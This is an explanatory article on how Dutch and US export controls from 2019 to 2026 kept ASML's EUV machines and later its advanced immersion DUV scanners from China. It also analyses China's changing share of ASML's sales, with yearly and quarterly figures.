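# Export controls on ASML's lithography machines and China's share of ASML's sales

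## How EUV machines were kept from China, 2018 to 2022

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which chip factories use to print circuits onto silicon wafers. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which are needed for the most advanced chips, and the main maker of older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Since 2019 the Dutch government has withheld the licence ASML needs to ship an EUV machine to China. Dutch and US rules of 2023 and 2024 extended the controls to the better DUV machines, and a bill before the US Congress in December 2026, the MATCH Act, would press US allies to stop selling China a whole class of DUV machines. China has meanwhile been one of ASML's biggest markets.

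ASML was founded in 1984 and has its headquarters in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands. In 2025 it sold 535 systems of all kinds, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, and took in €32.7 billion from machines, service and upgrades. A chip factory also needs equipment for etching, deposition and inspection, and it can choose among suppliers in the United States and Japan for most of that. But only ASML supplies EUV machines, and their export is subject to Dutch law, which is why so much of the argument over China's chip industry has involved the Dutch government.

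### How small a machine can print

A lithography machine, or scanner, shines light onto a mask carrying the pattern for one layer of a chip and focuses a shrunken image of it on a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. The factory then develops the resist, etches the pattern into the material below, and repeats the process for the next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and each must align with the one beneath it to within a few nanometres. Engineers call this precision overlay, and it later became a legal test for which machines may go to China.

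One formula governs the finest pattern that a single exposure can print:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row, or roughly the width of a line. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics bring to the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else, mainly the mask design, the angle of the illumination and the resist. Engineers can lower k1 with effort, but its physical minimum for a single exposure is 0.25.

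The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). The aperture of a lens cannot exceed 1 in air, and in practice it reached only about 0.93. Manufacturers raised it to 1.35 by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer, and scanners that use this method are called immersion machines. With k1 at 0.28, which is hard to achieve in mass production, the formula gives 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm.

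An EUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Its numerical aperture, 0.33, is much smaller than a DUV machine's, but with k1 at 0.32 its resolution is still finer, at 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 13 nm. The short wavelength also makes the machine very hard to build. Air and glass absorb this light, so it must travel through a vacuum and be focused by mirrors instead of lenses. The light comes from tin droplets that a laser heats to plasma.

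A factory without EUV can still get below a half-pitch of 40 nm by multi-patterning, building up one layer from several exposures. In the simplest version, it prints every second line, etches those, recoats the wafer and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Any error in placing the second exposure shifts half of the lines towards their neighbours, so good overlay is essential. Another method avoids this error. The factory prints temporary lines, grows a thin film on their side walls and then removes the lines, leaving two walls in place of each line. Doing this once halves the half-pitch to 20 nm, and doing it twice brings it to 10 nm. The walls form closed loops, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into usable wires.

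Double patterning matters for China because it lets a factory that cannot buy EUV machines make 7 nm chips, though at a higher cost. The term "7 nm" names a generation of chips, and nothing on the chip measures 7 nm. The densest wiring in that generation has a half-pitch of around 20 nm, which is too fine for a single immersion exposure but possible with double patterning. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC put its first 7 nm process into production in 2018 using only immersion machines.

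Each extra exposure requires its own coating, etching, cleaning and inspection, which lengthens a production run that already takes weeks. An immersion machine that exposes 300 wafers an hour completes only 75 an hour on a layer that needs four exposures. The current EUV machine exposes 230 an hour, according to ASML, and often needs only one exposure for such a layer. Extra exposures also lower yield, the share of chips that work. If twenty extra passes each spoiled 1% of the chips, a hypothetical rate, about 82% would survive (0.99 to the twentieth power). Both problems grow with each generation after 7 nm, because more layers need repeated exposures.

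### An order, a licence and no delivery

ASML needed a Dutch licence to send an EUV machine to China from the start. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty states coordinate their controls on goods with both civil and military uses, lists every scanner with a wavelength below 193 nm. For other scanners, it applies a version of the formula above, with k1 fixed at 0.35, and lists those with a result of 45 nm or less. The result for an immersion machine is 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or about 50 nm, so it stayed off the list, even though factories use it to print finer lines. The European Union includes the Wassenaar list in its dual-use regulation, and the member state concerned may grant a licence application, refuse it or leave it undecided.

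China's largest chip manufacturer, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, according to Silicon UK's *US 'Pressured' Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*. ASML has never named the customer; press reports identified it as SMIC. The Dutch government granted a licence the same year. The fullest account of what happened next is Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, from January 2020, which relies largely on unnamed people familiar with the US effort to cancel the sale.

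US officials first examined whether they could block the sale outright. Under the de minimis rule, US export law applied to a high-tech product made abroad and bound for China only if controlled US parts made up more than 25% of its value. For a machine priced at $150 million, that meant more than $37.5 million of controlled US parts. ASML makes the light source of its EUV machines in San Diego, so it was not obvious whether the machine would meet the threshold. The US Department of Commerce audited the machine, and one of Reuters' sources said it fell short.

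Sigrid Kaag, then the Dutch trade minister, explained the same 25% rule to parliament in April 2020 (Weverling, Wiersma and Kaag, *Vragen van de leden Weverling en Wiersma*, 2020). She added that the threshold is 0% for countries under a US arms embargo. China is one of them, but its 0% threshold applies to military goods, so an EUV machine fell under the 25% rule. By late 2019 the Department of Commerce was considering a lower threshold for some cases. Chip shares fell in February 2020 on news of such plans, which also prompted the questions to Kaag. She declined to respond to unconfirmed reports but said any state may add national controls to those the Wassenaar members agree on.

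US officials had no legal way to block the sale themselves, so they tried to persuade the Dutch government to do it. Reuters reported that they held at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials, including meetings at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. On 3 June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited The Hague, where he urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale, according to three sources. In public, Pompeo asked allies only not to "endanger our shared security interest" and did not mention chip equipment.

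ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June 2019. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House, where the deputy national security adviser, Charles Kupperman, raised the sale with Dutch officials. A former US official told Reuters that Rutte received an intelligence report there on the possible consequences of China acquiring the technology. The Dutch foreign ministry would normally have considered a renewal within eight weeks of the expiry, but its public database showed no new licence in that period. In January 2020 ASML said it was still waiting for a decision on a new request.

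Reuters judged that the pressure appeared to have worked. The sequence of events fits that reading, but the licence expired before the White House visit, so the intelligence report could have influenced only the decision about renewal. No Dutch official confirmed the link. Rutte's office declined to comment, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that the government has sovereign discretion over such licences and does not discuss individual cases.

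The Dutch government gave no other reason. Kaag's answer to Weverling and colleagues describes case-by-case control before export, with national security among the interests at stake. A 2024 government answer to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, says the criteria are the nature of the goods, the stated end use and the end user. Neither answer explains why an application that passed in 2018 did not pass in 2019. The Dutch Financial Times described a government under pressure from both the United States and China, and a parliament in which nearly every party insisted that the Netherlands decides for itself, which gave the government good reason to say little.

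Until 30 June 2019, ASML held a valid licence to export an EUV machine to China and could lawfully have shipped it. The machine stayed in the Netherlands because the Dutch government decided not to grant a second licence, and a later government could have granted one without changing any law. Later accounts often describe the outcome as a ban, which is too strong for this period. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, writes that EUV machines "have never been exportable to China". Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* attributes the bar to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates which goods its members control but does not oblige them to refuse a licence.

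The commercial cost to ASML was modest at the time. The company expected its Chinese sales to rise in 2020 even without the EUV licence, because it could still ship older equipment.

### The US rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce issued rules aimed at China's advanced chip industry as a whole. The rules required exporters to get a licence before sending US equipment to any factory in China that made logic chips of the 16 or 14 nm class or better, working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. The department would refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories by default. The rules also restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence chips.

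For a Dutch company, the restrictions on people were more novel. From 12 October, "US persons" needed a licence to support chip production at those factories, including by shipping or servicing equipment, even if US export law did not cover the equipment itself. The term meant US citizens and permanent residents wherever they worked, companies under US law and anyone in the United States. The de minimis calculation that had frustrated US officials in 2019 did not apply to this restriction, so an American engineer at ASML would need a licence to repair a machine in an advanced Chinese factory even if it contained no American parts.

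ASML told its US staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rules. Later that month its chief executive, Peter Wennink, said the company expected only a limited direct effect on its shipments in 2023. It expected this because an engineer who was not a US person could still install and maintain a Dutch immersion machine in a Chinese factory, provided that the machine's US content stayed under the threshold, and the Netherlands did not yet require a licence to export such machines. The US government again needed Dutch cooperation to close that gap.

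### Whether an EUV machine has reached China

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had used a series of meetings with ASML's senior executives to raise the possibility that an EUV machine was in China. Gore-Langton writes that Lutnick told them the US government believed one could be operating there. Shah, Dey and Peverieri report in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* that the company replied that it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China", or any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine".

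US officials have published no evidence for the suspicion. Several told Bloomberg anonymously that they had information about exports of equipment associated with EUV, including systems for transporting the machines, but declined to show it because it was sensitive. ASML's denial may not cover such systems, since a transport frame is arguably not equipment for use "in" an EUV machine. Even if the officials are right about the transport equipment, that would not show that an EUV machine was also sent to China, let alone that one is working in a Chinese factory.

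ASML has further evidence that none of its EUV machines are in China, though most of it comes from the company itself. Bloomberg obtained an internal ASML presentation that lists 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 retired, with none in China. According to Tom's Hardware, the one that SMIC bought is still in the Netherlands. The presentation also says that machines in the field communicate continuously with ASML, so the company would notice an interruption or unusual activity, and that customers cannot dismantle, move and reinstall a machine without its help. These safeguards are more convincing for the 314 machines in use than for the 26 retired ones, which presumably send no signal. For the retired machines, outsiders have to rely on ASML's records.

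The physical facts also favour ASML. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in several cargo aircraft, and needs long installation and calibration before it can print anything. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, found that some people in the industry ridiculed Lutnick's reported concern.

The Dutch government has avoided vouching for ASML. The trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, told parliament on 10 July that the authorities act when there is cause for enforcement and that there was none at present. Sjoerdsma would not say whether the US government had shared any evidence. An internal memo from a week earlier, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), refers to the substance of the Bloomberg article as rumours.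 That is some evidence of how Dutch officials saw the matter, but they may not have seen whatever US officials were holding back.

ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has since repeated that the company knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running, in an interview covered by 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). The public evidence makes it very probable that no ASML EUV machine has reached China, but Shah and colleagues note an earlier Reuters report of a Chinese EUV prototype built by a team of former ASML engineers. Chinese factories still depend on DUV machines for chips in production, and Liu describes them as trying to push multi-patterning further while access to the best DUV machines tightens.

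## The rules on immersion machines, 2023 and 2024

At the start of 2023, ASML could ship any of its immersion machines to China without a Dutch licence. The Netherlands began requiring licences for the newest models in September 2023. The United States added controls on two older models that November, but only for some Chinese factories, and the Netherlands took over licensing those two models in September 2024. Both governments sort the machines by overlay.

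### How overlay sorts the machines

The Dutch government outlined its plans on 8 March 2023, according to ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023). The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, signed the regulation on 23 June. The government gazette, the Staatscourant, published it on 30 June as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and it took effect on 1 September. It prohibits exporting the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister.

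A scanner that uses 193 nm light is on the list if it meets two tests. The first is a resolution of 45 nm or less. This is also the Wassenaar threshold, but the Dutch formula for resolution sets k1 at 0.25 instead of 0.35. That change brings immersion machines under the threshold, with a resolution of 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm, compared with 50 nm under the Wassenaar formula. The best dry machine, with an aperture of 0.93, has a resolution of about 52 nm and stays off the list.

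The second test is an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. The regulation uses dedicated chuck overlay, which is how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one that the same machine printed earlier. The chuck is the table that holds the wafer. A factory that prints successive layers on different machines will usually see larger errors than this measure shows.

ASML's NXT:2000i and all later immersion models, including the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, meet both tests. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) noted that the Dutch government did not control the company's other DUV machines at that point. A few months later, the US government added machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm but no higher than 2.40 nm to its controls, a class that includes the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

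These two models sit around the middle of ASML's range, according to Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch Government*. But a 1980i has the same wavelength and aperture as the newest immersion machine, so a single exposure can print equally fine lines. The machines differ in how accurately they align one exposure with another, which matters in multi-patterning. Suppose a factory uses two exposures to print 20 nm lines with 20 nm gaps. If the second exposure lands 1.5 nm off, the gaps become 18.5 and 21.5 nm. If it lands 2.4 nm off, they become 17.6 and 22.4 nm. The larger error will spoil more chips, but the factory can still make the 7 nm generation. Factories also use the 1980i for ordinary 28 nm chips, which makes it hard to block one use without the other.

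### What the first Dutch regulation covered

The regulation applies to exports to any destination outside the European Union and does not mention China. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) describes it as country-neutral. An applicant must name the recipient, the end user and the final destination, and the minister may attach conditions to a licence. The ministry expected 24 applications at the start and 20 a year after that. These figures cover all the listed equipment, including some deposition machines that ASML does not make.

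ASML expected case-by-case decisions on export licenses, but Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* said it was no secret that Chinese customers would probably be turned down. It also cited a Reuters report that the US government was not satisfied with the Dutch limits.

### The US rule of October 2023

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency of the US Department of Commerce, released a rule that went further, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The rule took effect on 17 November and lists both overlay classes, up to 1.50 nm and from 1.50 to 2.40 nm.

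For the second class, the bureau also lowered the de minimis threshold that had stopped US officials in 2019. It fell from 25% to zero for machines meant for making advanced logic chips, those of the 16 or 14 nm class or better. Any controlled US content in a 1980i now brought its sale to a factory making such chips under US law. The bureau would refuse a licence by default, except for factories in China that belong to US or allied companies.

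The zero threshold did not apply if the exporting country had the machine on its own control list. Japan had listed immersion machines in July 2023, which exempted exports by Nikon, the other established maker. The Netherlands had listed only the class up to 1.50 nm. The provision was therefore aimed in practice at ASML, and the Dutch government could exempt ASML's other immersion machines by adding them to its list.

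Companies commenting on the October 2022 rules had warned that controls by one country alone would lead foreign manufacturers to remove US parts from their products. The bureau replied that the security concerns were too urgent to wait for agreement among the Wassenaar members, which it said it was still seeking. The zero threshold makes such a redesign harder, because ASML would have to replace every controlled US part rather than just enough to get below 25%. It also gives a manufacturer that can replace them all more reason to do so.

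In the same rule, the bureau eased one burden on ASML by revising the restrictions on US persons so that they would not unduly hinder Americans from working for companies based in closely allied countries.

In its *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), ASML said it understood that the rule would affect only a limited number of Chinese factories. The company expected the rule to change the regional split of its sales in the medium to long term, but not its overall financial outlook.

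### The licence withdrawn at the end of 2023

On 1 January 2024, ASML announced in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of a licence covering 2023 shipments of the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The withdrawal affected a small number of customers in China, the company said.

The announcement showed that the Dutch government had licensed some exports of the most tightly controlled immersion machines to China, despite the expectation of refusals. It also showed that a licence gives a customer little security. Under the 2023 regulation, the minister can withdraw a licence if the application contained errors, if the exporter broke the licence's conditions, or for reasons of national foreign and security policy. ASML did not say which ground applied. The licence covered shipments in 2023 only, so the withdrawal can only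 have affected the last deliveries under it.

### Why The Hague took over from Washington

For most of 2024, ASML had to apply to the Dutch government for a license to export a 2000i and to the US government for one to export a 1980i to an advanced factory. Verdict reports that the company struggled to keep up with the separate requirements, and that members of the Dutch parliament asked how US licensing of a Dutch machine affected the country's sovereignty.

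Schreinemacher's successor, Reinette Klever, signed an extension of the Dutch rules on 2 September 2024. It was published in the Staatscourant on 6 September as *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) and took effect the next day. It added the class from 1.50 to 2.40 nm, on the ground that these machines can also be relevant to making chips for advanced military uses. Once the class was on the Dutch list, the exception in the US rule applied, so ASML had to seek licences for the 1970i and 1980i from the Dutch government instead of the US government. Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) described this as "effectively retaking oversight".

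ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called the requirement a technical change with no expected effect on the company's finances. But it also widened the legal controls. The US rule had covered only factories making advanced logic chips, while the Dutch requirement covers every customer outside the EU, including Chinese factories whose most advanced chips are 28 nm. The Government of the Netherlands said in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that it would judge each application separately and that "this is not an export ban". Since ASML expected no financial effect, its statement suggests that it expected licences for the less advanced factories.

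Covering every customer has an advantage for enforcement, because it at least gave the Dutch government a named end user for each newly exported 1980i, wherever the machine first went. One commenter on the US rules had warned that Chinese chip manufacturers might resell equipment to companies that make military products. The bureau answered that such transfers already needed US permission and that equipment suppliers usually have staff on site.

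| Model | Overlay class | Whose licence, and from when | For which customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i | 1.50 nm or less | Dutch, from 1 September 2023 | All outside the EU |
| NXT:1970i, 1980i | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | US, from 17 November 2023 to 6 September 2024 | Chinese factories making advanced logic chips |
| NXT:1970i, 1980i | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | Dutch, from 7 September 2024 | All outside the EU |
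| Dry DUV machines | Not covered | None under these rules | – |

An order for a 1980i from a Chinese-owned factory shows the effect of these rules, assuming immediate delivery and US content below 25%. In early 2023, ASML needed no licence from the Dutch or US government, whatever the factory made, as long as no US person took part in a sale to an advanced factory. In December 2023, ASML could ship freely if the factory made 28 nm chips, but needed a US licence, which it would probably not get, if the factory made 14 nm logic chips. In October 2024, ASML needed a Dutch licence in both cases, and the Dutch government decided based on the end user and the intended use.

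The law applies according to the date of export, which can be months after the order. A factory that ordered a 1980i in early 2023 but was still waiting for it that December fell under the US rule. Chinese buyers therefore had good reason to order early and press for quick delivery.

### The US rule of December 2024

The next US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), took effect on 2 December 2024, with compliance for many of its provisions due by 31 December. The bureau had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying chip equipment made outside the United States, and it used another legal tool to reach those sales.

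A foreign direct product rule extends US export law to goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. Unlike the de minimis rule, it depends on how the product or its components were made. The December rule covers equipment containing even one chip from a plant that relies on US tools. The bureau presumes that every chip comes from such a plant, so the rule would cover almost any modern scanner.

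One new rule of this kind covers certain advanced equipment bound for China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of equipment for Chinese companies that the bureau singled out on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive US goods. Fortune (2024) reported that 140 companies faced new restrictions that day.

ASML escaped most of this because the bureau exempted exports from a group of allied countries. Bits&Chips' *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown* lists the Netherlands among them and explains that the United States expected these countries to adopt their own rules. The bureau justified the exemption on the grounds that their governments belong to the multilateral control regimes and have the power to control the equipment themselves.

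The exemption applies to exports from the Netherlands, so it does not cover machines already in China. A Dutch-owned company still needs a US licence to transfer a machine of the 1980i's class from another user in China to one of the singled-out companies.

ASML told investors that it expected no direct material effect, and Euronews (2024) reported that ASML's shares closed up 0.9%. But the US government had also added more Chinese factory locations to its restrictions. According to Evertiq's *ASML assess the impact from updated export restrictions*, ASML acknowledged that its exports of immersion machines to those sites could suffer if the Dutch authorities reached a similar security assessment. The Dutch government said it shared the US concerns and was studying the rule, according to *ASML not changing guidance after new US crackdown on China chip exports* (Sterling, 2024).

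At the end of 2024, ASML could sell dry DUV machines to China without a Dutch licence. It could sell a 1970i or 1980i if the Dutch government approved the customer. The same condition applied to the 2000i and better machines, but approval was much less likely. US restrictions could still apply to a sale that involved enough US content.

### Parts, service and the changes of 2025

A scanner needs parts and maintenance throughout its life. Since 2023 the Dutch regulation has covered parts and accessories "specially designed" for a controlled machine, software specially designed for its use, and the technology necessary for that use. It has no separate licence for service, but the EU's definition of use includes maintenance and repair. The EU's general notes, however, exempt the minimum know-how needed to repair a machine whose export a government has authorised.

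In September 2024 the Dutch government extended the same terms to the 1970i and 1980i. A Chinese factory that had bought a 1980i without a licence requirement in 2022 could keep running it, but ASML now needed a licence to send the factory a specially designed part from the Netherlands. Each time the government changed the list, it left existing licences valid until their expiry date, so ASML could keep delivering under them without reapplying.

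The US rules add checks where US law covers the part or service. Under the December 2024 rule, suppliers must investigate before they service a machine that has been altered since its export for more advanced production, and must look closely at any new customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List.

The Dutch government tightened its list again six weeks after the US rule. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), of 15 January, took effect on 1 April 2025. It adds certain measuring and inspection machines, software that optimises mask patterns for DUV machines, and any equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion machine by 1% or more. On a machine that exposes 300 wafers an hour, an upgrade that adds three wafers an hour therefore requires a licence. The US rule had also added measuring equipment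 and software, so the Dutch government seems to have followed it at least in part, as the US government expected. It did not copy the US list of companies.

With effect from 15 November 2025, the Dutch government removed the more advanced machines, the class up to 1.50 nm, from its national control list, after the European Commission had added them to the EU's common dual-use list. It did so through the *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), published in the Staatscourant. ASML must still apply to the Dutch authorities to export a 2000i, but the Dutch government can no longer drop that requirement on its own. The 1970i and 1980i remain under the national regulation, which a Dutch minister can change alone.

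## How much China bought, and its share of ASML's sales, 2018 to 2026

Customers in China bought €2.9 billion worth of machines, service and upgrades from ASML in 2022, and €10.2 billion worth in 2024. Neither total included any EUV machines. The 2024 total was the highest of any year, although the Dutch and US governments had restricted immersion machines in the meantime.

### Two measures of China's share

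ASML's quarterly results give China's share of net system sales, the revenue from machines alone. Its annual reports also give China's share of total net sales, which include service and upgrades. China accounted for 41% of net system sales and 36.1% of total net sales in 2024, and for 33% and 29.1% in 2025.

The second pair of figures is lower because factories in China buy relatively little service. In 2024 ASML took in €21.8 billion from machines and €6.5 billion from service and upgrades, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. China's 41% of the machine revenue comes to about €8.9 billion, and its 36.1% of the total to €10.2 billion. China therefore spent about €1.3 billion on service and upgrades, roughly a fifth of ASML's revenue from them. A growing part of that revenue comes from upgrades to EUV machines, which China does not have.

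News reports often confuse China's share of ASML's machine sales with its share of total sales. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) describes 33%, China's share of machine sales in 2025, as its share of "total sales". The Taipei Times (2025) applies 42%, China's share of machine sales in the third quarter of 2025, to ASML's business as a whole. Multiplying 33% by ASML's total net sales in 2025, €32.7 billion, gives €10.8 billion for China, when the correct figure is about €9.5 billion.

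Both measures count sales by the location of the factory. They exclude Taiwan and include sales to factories in mainland China that foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix own, so a sale to China is not always a sale to a Chinese company.

### Sales to China by year

The yearly figures below use total net sales, from ASML's annual reports. The last row is the company's forecast.

| Year | Total net sales | China's share of total net sales | Sales to China |
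|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | €10.9bn | 17% | €1.8bn |
| 2019 | €11.8bn | 12% | €1.4bn |
| 2020 | €14.0bn | 17% | €2.3bn |
| 2021 | €18.6bn | 15% | €2.7bn |
| 2022 | €21.2bn | 14% | €2.9bn |
| 2023 | €27.6bn | 26% | €7.3bn |
| 2024 | €28.3bn | 36% | €10.2bn |
| 2025 | €32.7bn | 29% | €9.5bn |
| 2026 (forecast) | €44–45bn | about 20% | €8.8–9.0bn |

Until 2022, China accounted for between 12% and 17% of ASML's sales. Sales to China doubled between 2019 and 2022, but ASML's sales elsewhere grew almost as fast. In 2023, sales to China rose to two and a half times their 2022 level, and they have stayed above €7 billion a year since.

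ASML expects total net sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *订单谈到2030年，国际巨头，业绩爆发* (2026). China should account for about 20% of that total, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026), which cites the same October results. These forecasts imply that China's share will have nearly halved since 2024, while the value of sales to China will have fallen by only about an eighth. Sales to the rest of the world will have almost doubled, from €18 billion to more than €35 billion. Much of that growth is in EUV. ASML plans to deliver about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026).

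ASML had also forecast 20% in January 2026, when it expected total sales of only €34 billion to €39 billion, so 20% meant €6.8 billion to €7.8 billion. In July, chief financial officer Roger Dassen kept the percentage unchanged but said that the amount had risen with the total (钛媒体, *阿斯麦CFO：2026年中国大陆市场销售额占比预计维持在20%左右*, 2026). The midpoint of expected sales to China rose by about €1.6 billion in nine months, while the published share stayed at 20%.

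### Sales to China by quarter

The quarterly figures use net system sales, so they cover machines only. The amounts in the last column are each quarter's machine sales multiplied by China's share.

| Quarter | Net system sales | China's share of net system sales | Machines sold to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | €5.3bn | 8% | €0.4bn |
| Q2 2023 | €5.6bn | 24% | €1.3bn |
| Q3 2023 | €5.3bn | 46% | €2.4bn |
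| Q4 2023 | €5.7bn | 39% | €2.2bn |
| Q1 2024 | €4.0bn | 49% | €1.9bn |
| Q2 2024 | €4.8bn | 49% | €2.3bn |
| Q3 2024 | €5.9bn | 47% | €2.8bn |
| Q4 2024 | €7.1bn | 27% | €1.9bn |
| Q1 2025 | €5.7bn | 27% | €1.5bn |
| Q2 2025 | €5.6bn | 27% | €1.5bn |
| Q3 2025 | €5.6bn | 42% | €2.3bn |
| Q4 2025 | €7.6bn | 36% | €2.7bn |

China's share of ASML's sales rose from 8% to 46% within six months in 2023 and stood near half for the first three quarters of 2024. It then dropped to 27% and stayed there until the middle of 2025. *ASML Q3 2025 slides* (2025) shows the share then rising from 27% to 42% in one quarter, which made China ASML's largest market again. ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* (2025) notes that this was still below the 47% of a year earlier.

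China's share of ASML's sales in a quarter is a poor measure of how much it bought, because the share also depends on sales to other customers. China bought €1.9 billion of machines in both the first and fourth quarters of 2024, but this was 49% of sales in the first quarter, when total sales were weak, and 27% in the fourth, when they were strong. China's fourth-quarter purchases were about a third below the previous quarter's record, but the fall only returned them to their level at the start of the year.

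The same effect appears in 2026. ASML's machine sales were €6.3 billion in the first quarter and €6.6 billion in the second, based on the totals in ASML (2026), and €8.4 billion in the third. 虎嗅网 puts China's share at 23% in the third quarter and calls this a marked recovery, so the share must have been lower in the spring. It applies the 23% to total sales and gets €2.7 billion. ASML's quarterly breakdown normally covers only machines, and on that basis China bought €1.9 billion, the same as in the quarter when its share was 49%.

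### Why purchases rose

ASML's explanation is that it was filling old orders. During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, customers ordered more machines than the company could build. Dassen said in October 2023 that ASML had filled well under half of its Chinese customers' orders over the previous two years. When manufacturers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023, ASML had machines to spare and sent them to waiting Chinese customers.

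This fits the beginning of the surge well. It explains why China's share was only 8% in early 2023, when other customers still had priority, and why it then rose so fast, since orders placed that spring could hardly have produced so many deliveries by the summer. It also implies that sales to China should have fallen and stayed down once ASML had worked through the old orders, and for three quarters from late 2024 they seemed to be doing so.

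Weak demand elsewhere is part of that account, but it can raise China's share without any increase in Chinese buying. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, China's share rose by ten percentage points even though sales to China fell from €2.2 billion to €1.9 billion, so the whole increase came from a drop in sales to other customers. China's purchases in euros more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, and weak demand elsewhere could explain this only by freeing machines that Chinese customers already wanted.

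Chinese manufacturers also had a reason to buy before new rules took effect. If that was the main cause, deliveries should have peaked just before each deadline and dropped after it. Purchases did rise around two deadlines, nearly doubling in the third quarter of 2023, when the first Dutch rules on immersion machines began, and reaching their record in the third quarter of 2024, when the Dutch government added the older models. They fell sharply after the second deadline but hardly at all after the first, although Chinese factories making less advanced chips could still buy the older immersion machines freely at that point and had good reason to keep doing so. No comparable Dutch deadline followed the rise in late 2025, though buyers may have feared a wider ban.

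Deliveries are also an imprecise test of this idea, because months can pass between an order and a shipment. Some orders that ASML counted as old in 2023 may have been placed in 2022 by factories that expected restrictions, so the backlog and the rush to buy early could partly be the same orders. Dassen dismissed concerns about stockpiling in October 2025, according to Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge*. ASML's engineers install the machines, so the company is well placed to know how many stand unused. But it also has an interest in the answer, because a customer that is stockpiling will eventually stop buying, and evidence of stockpiling would strengthen the case for tighter controls.

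The remaining explanation is that China was building many factories, mostly for older types of chips, such as those used in cars and household appliances. These factories need DUV machines and can still buy them. Construction on this scale takes years, so if this explanation is right, purchases should rise and fall with building schedules but stay high after the old orders are filled and the deadlines have passed.

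### ASML's forecasts for China

ASML's record of forecasting Chinese sales is the best test of these explanations. The company underestimated Chinese purchases three times. If China had mainly been receiving machines it ordered long ago, ASML should have been able to predict fairly closely from its order book when those deliveries would run out.

In October 2024, ASML (2024) expected total sales of €30 billion to €35 billion for 2025, and Dassen said that China's share would be around 20%, which implied sales to China of €6 billion to €7 billion. Chinese customers bought €9.5 billion. By July 2025 the company had raised its forecast of China's share to around 25%, which was still too low. Caixin Global compares the 25% with an outcome of 33%. But if the forecast referred to total net sales, as ASML's forecasts for 2026 do, the right comparison is 29.1%, and the forecast was too low by four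 percentage points rather than eight, or about €1.4 billion.

In October 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in an interview (ASML, 2025) that Chinese demand would be "significantly lower in 2026" than in 2024 and 2025. Van Gerven (2025) also wrote, in the trade article *ASML remains cautious about 2026*, that China's "buying spree is fading". But in the last quarter of 2025 China bought €2.7 billion of machines, close to its record. The January 2026 forecast implied that sales to China would fall by 18% to 28% in 2026. The current forecast implies a fall of 5% to 7%.

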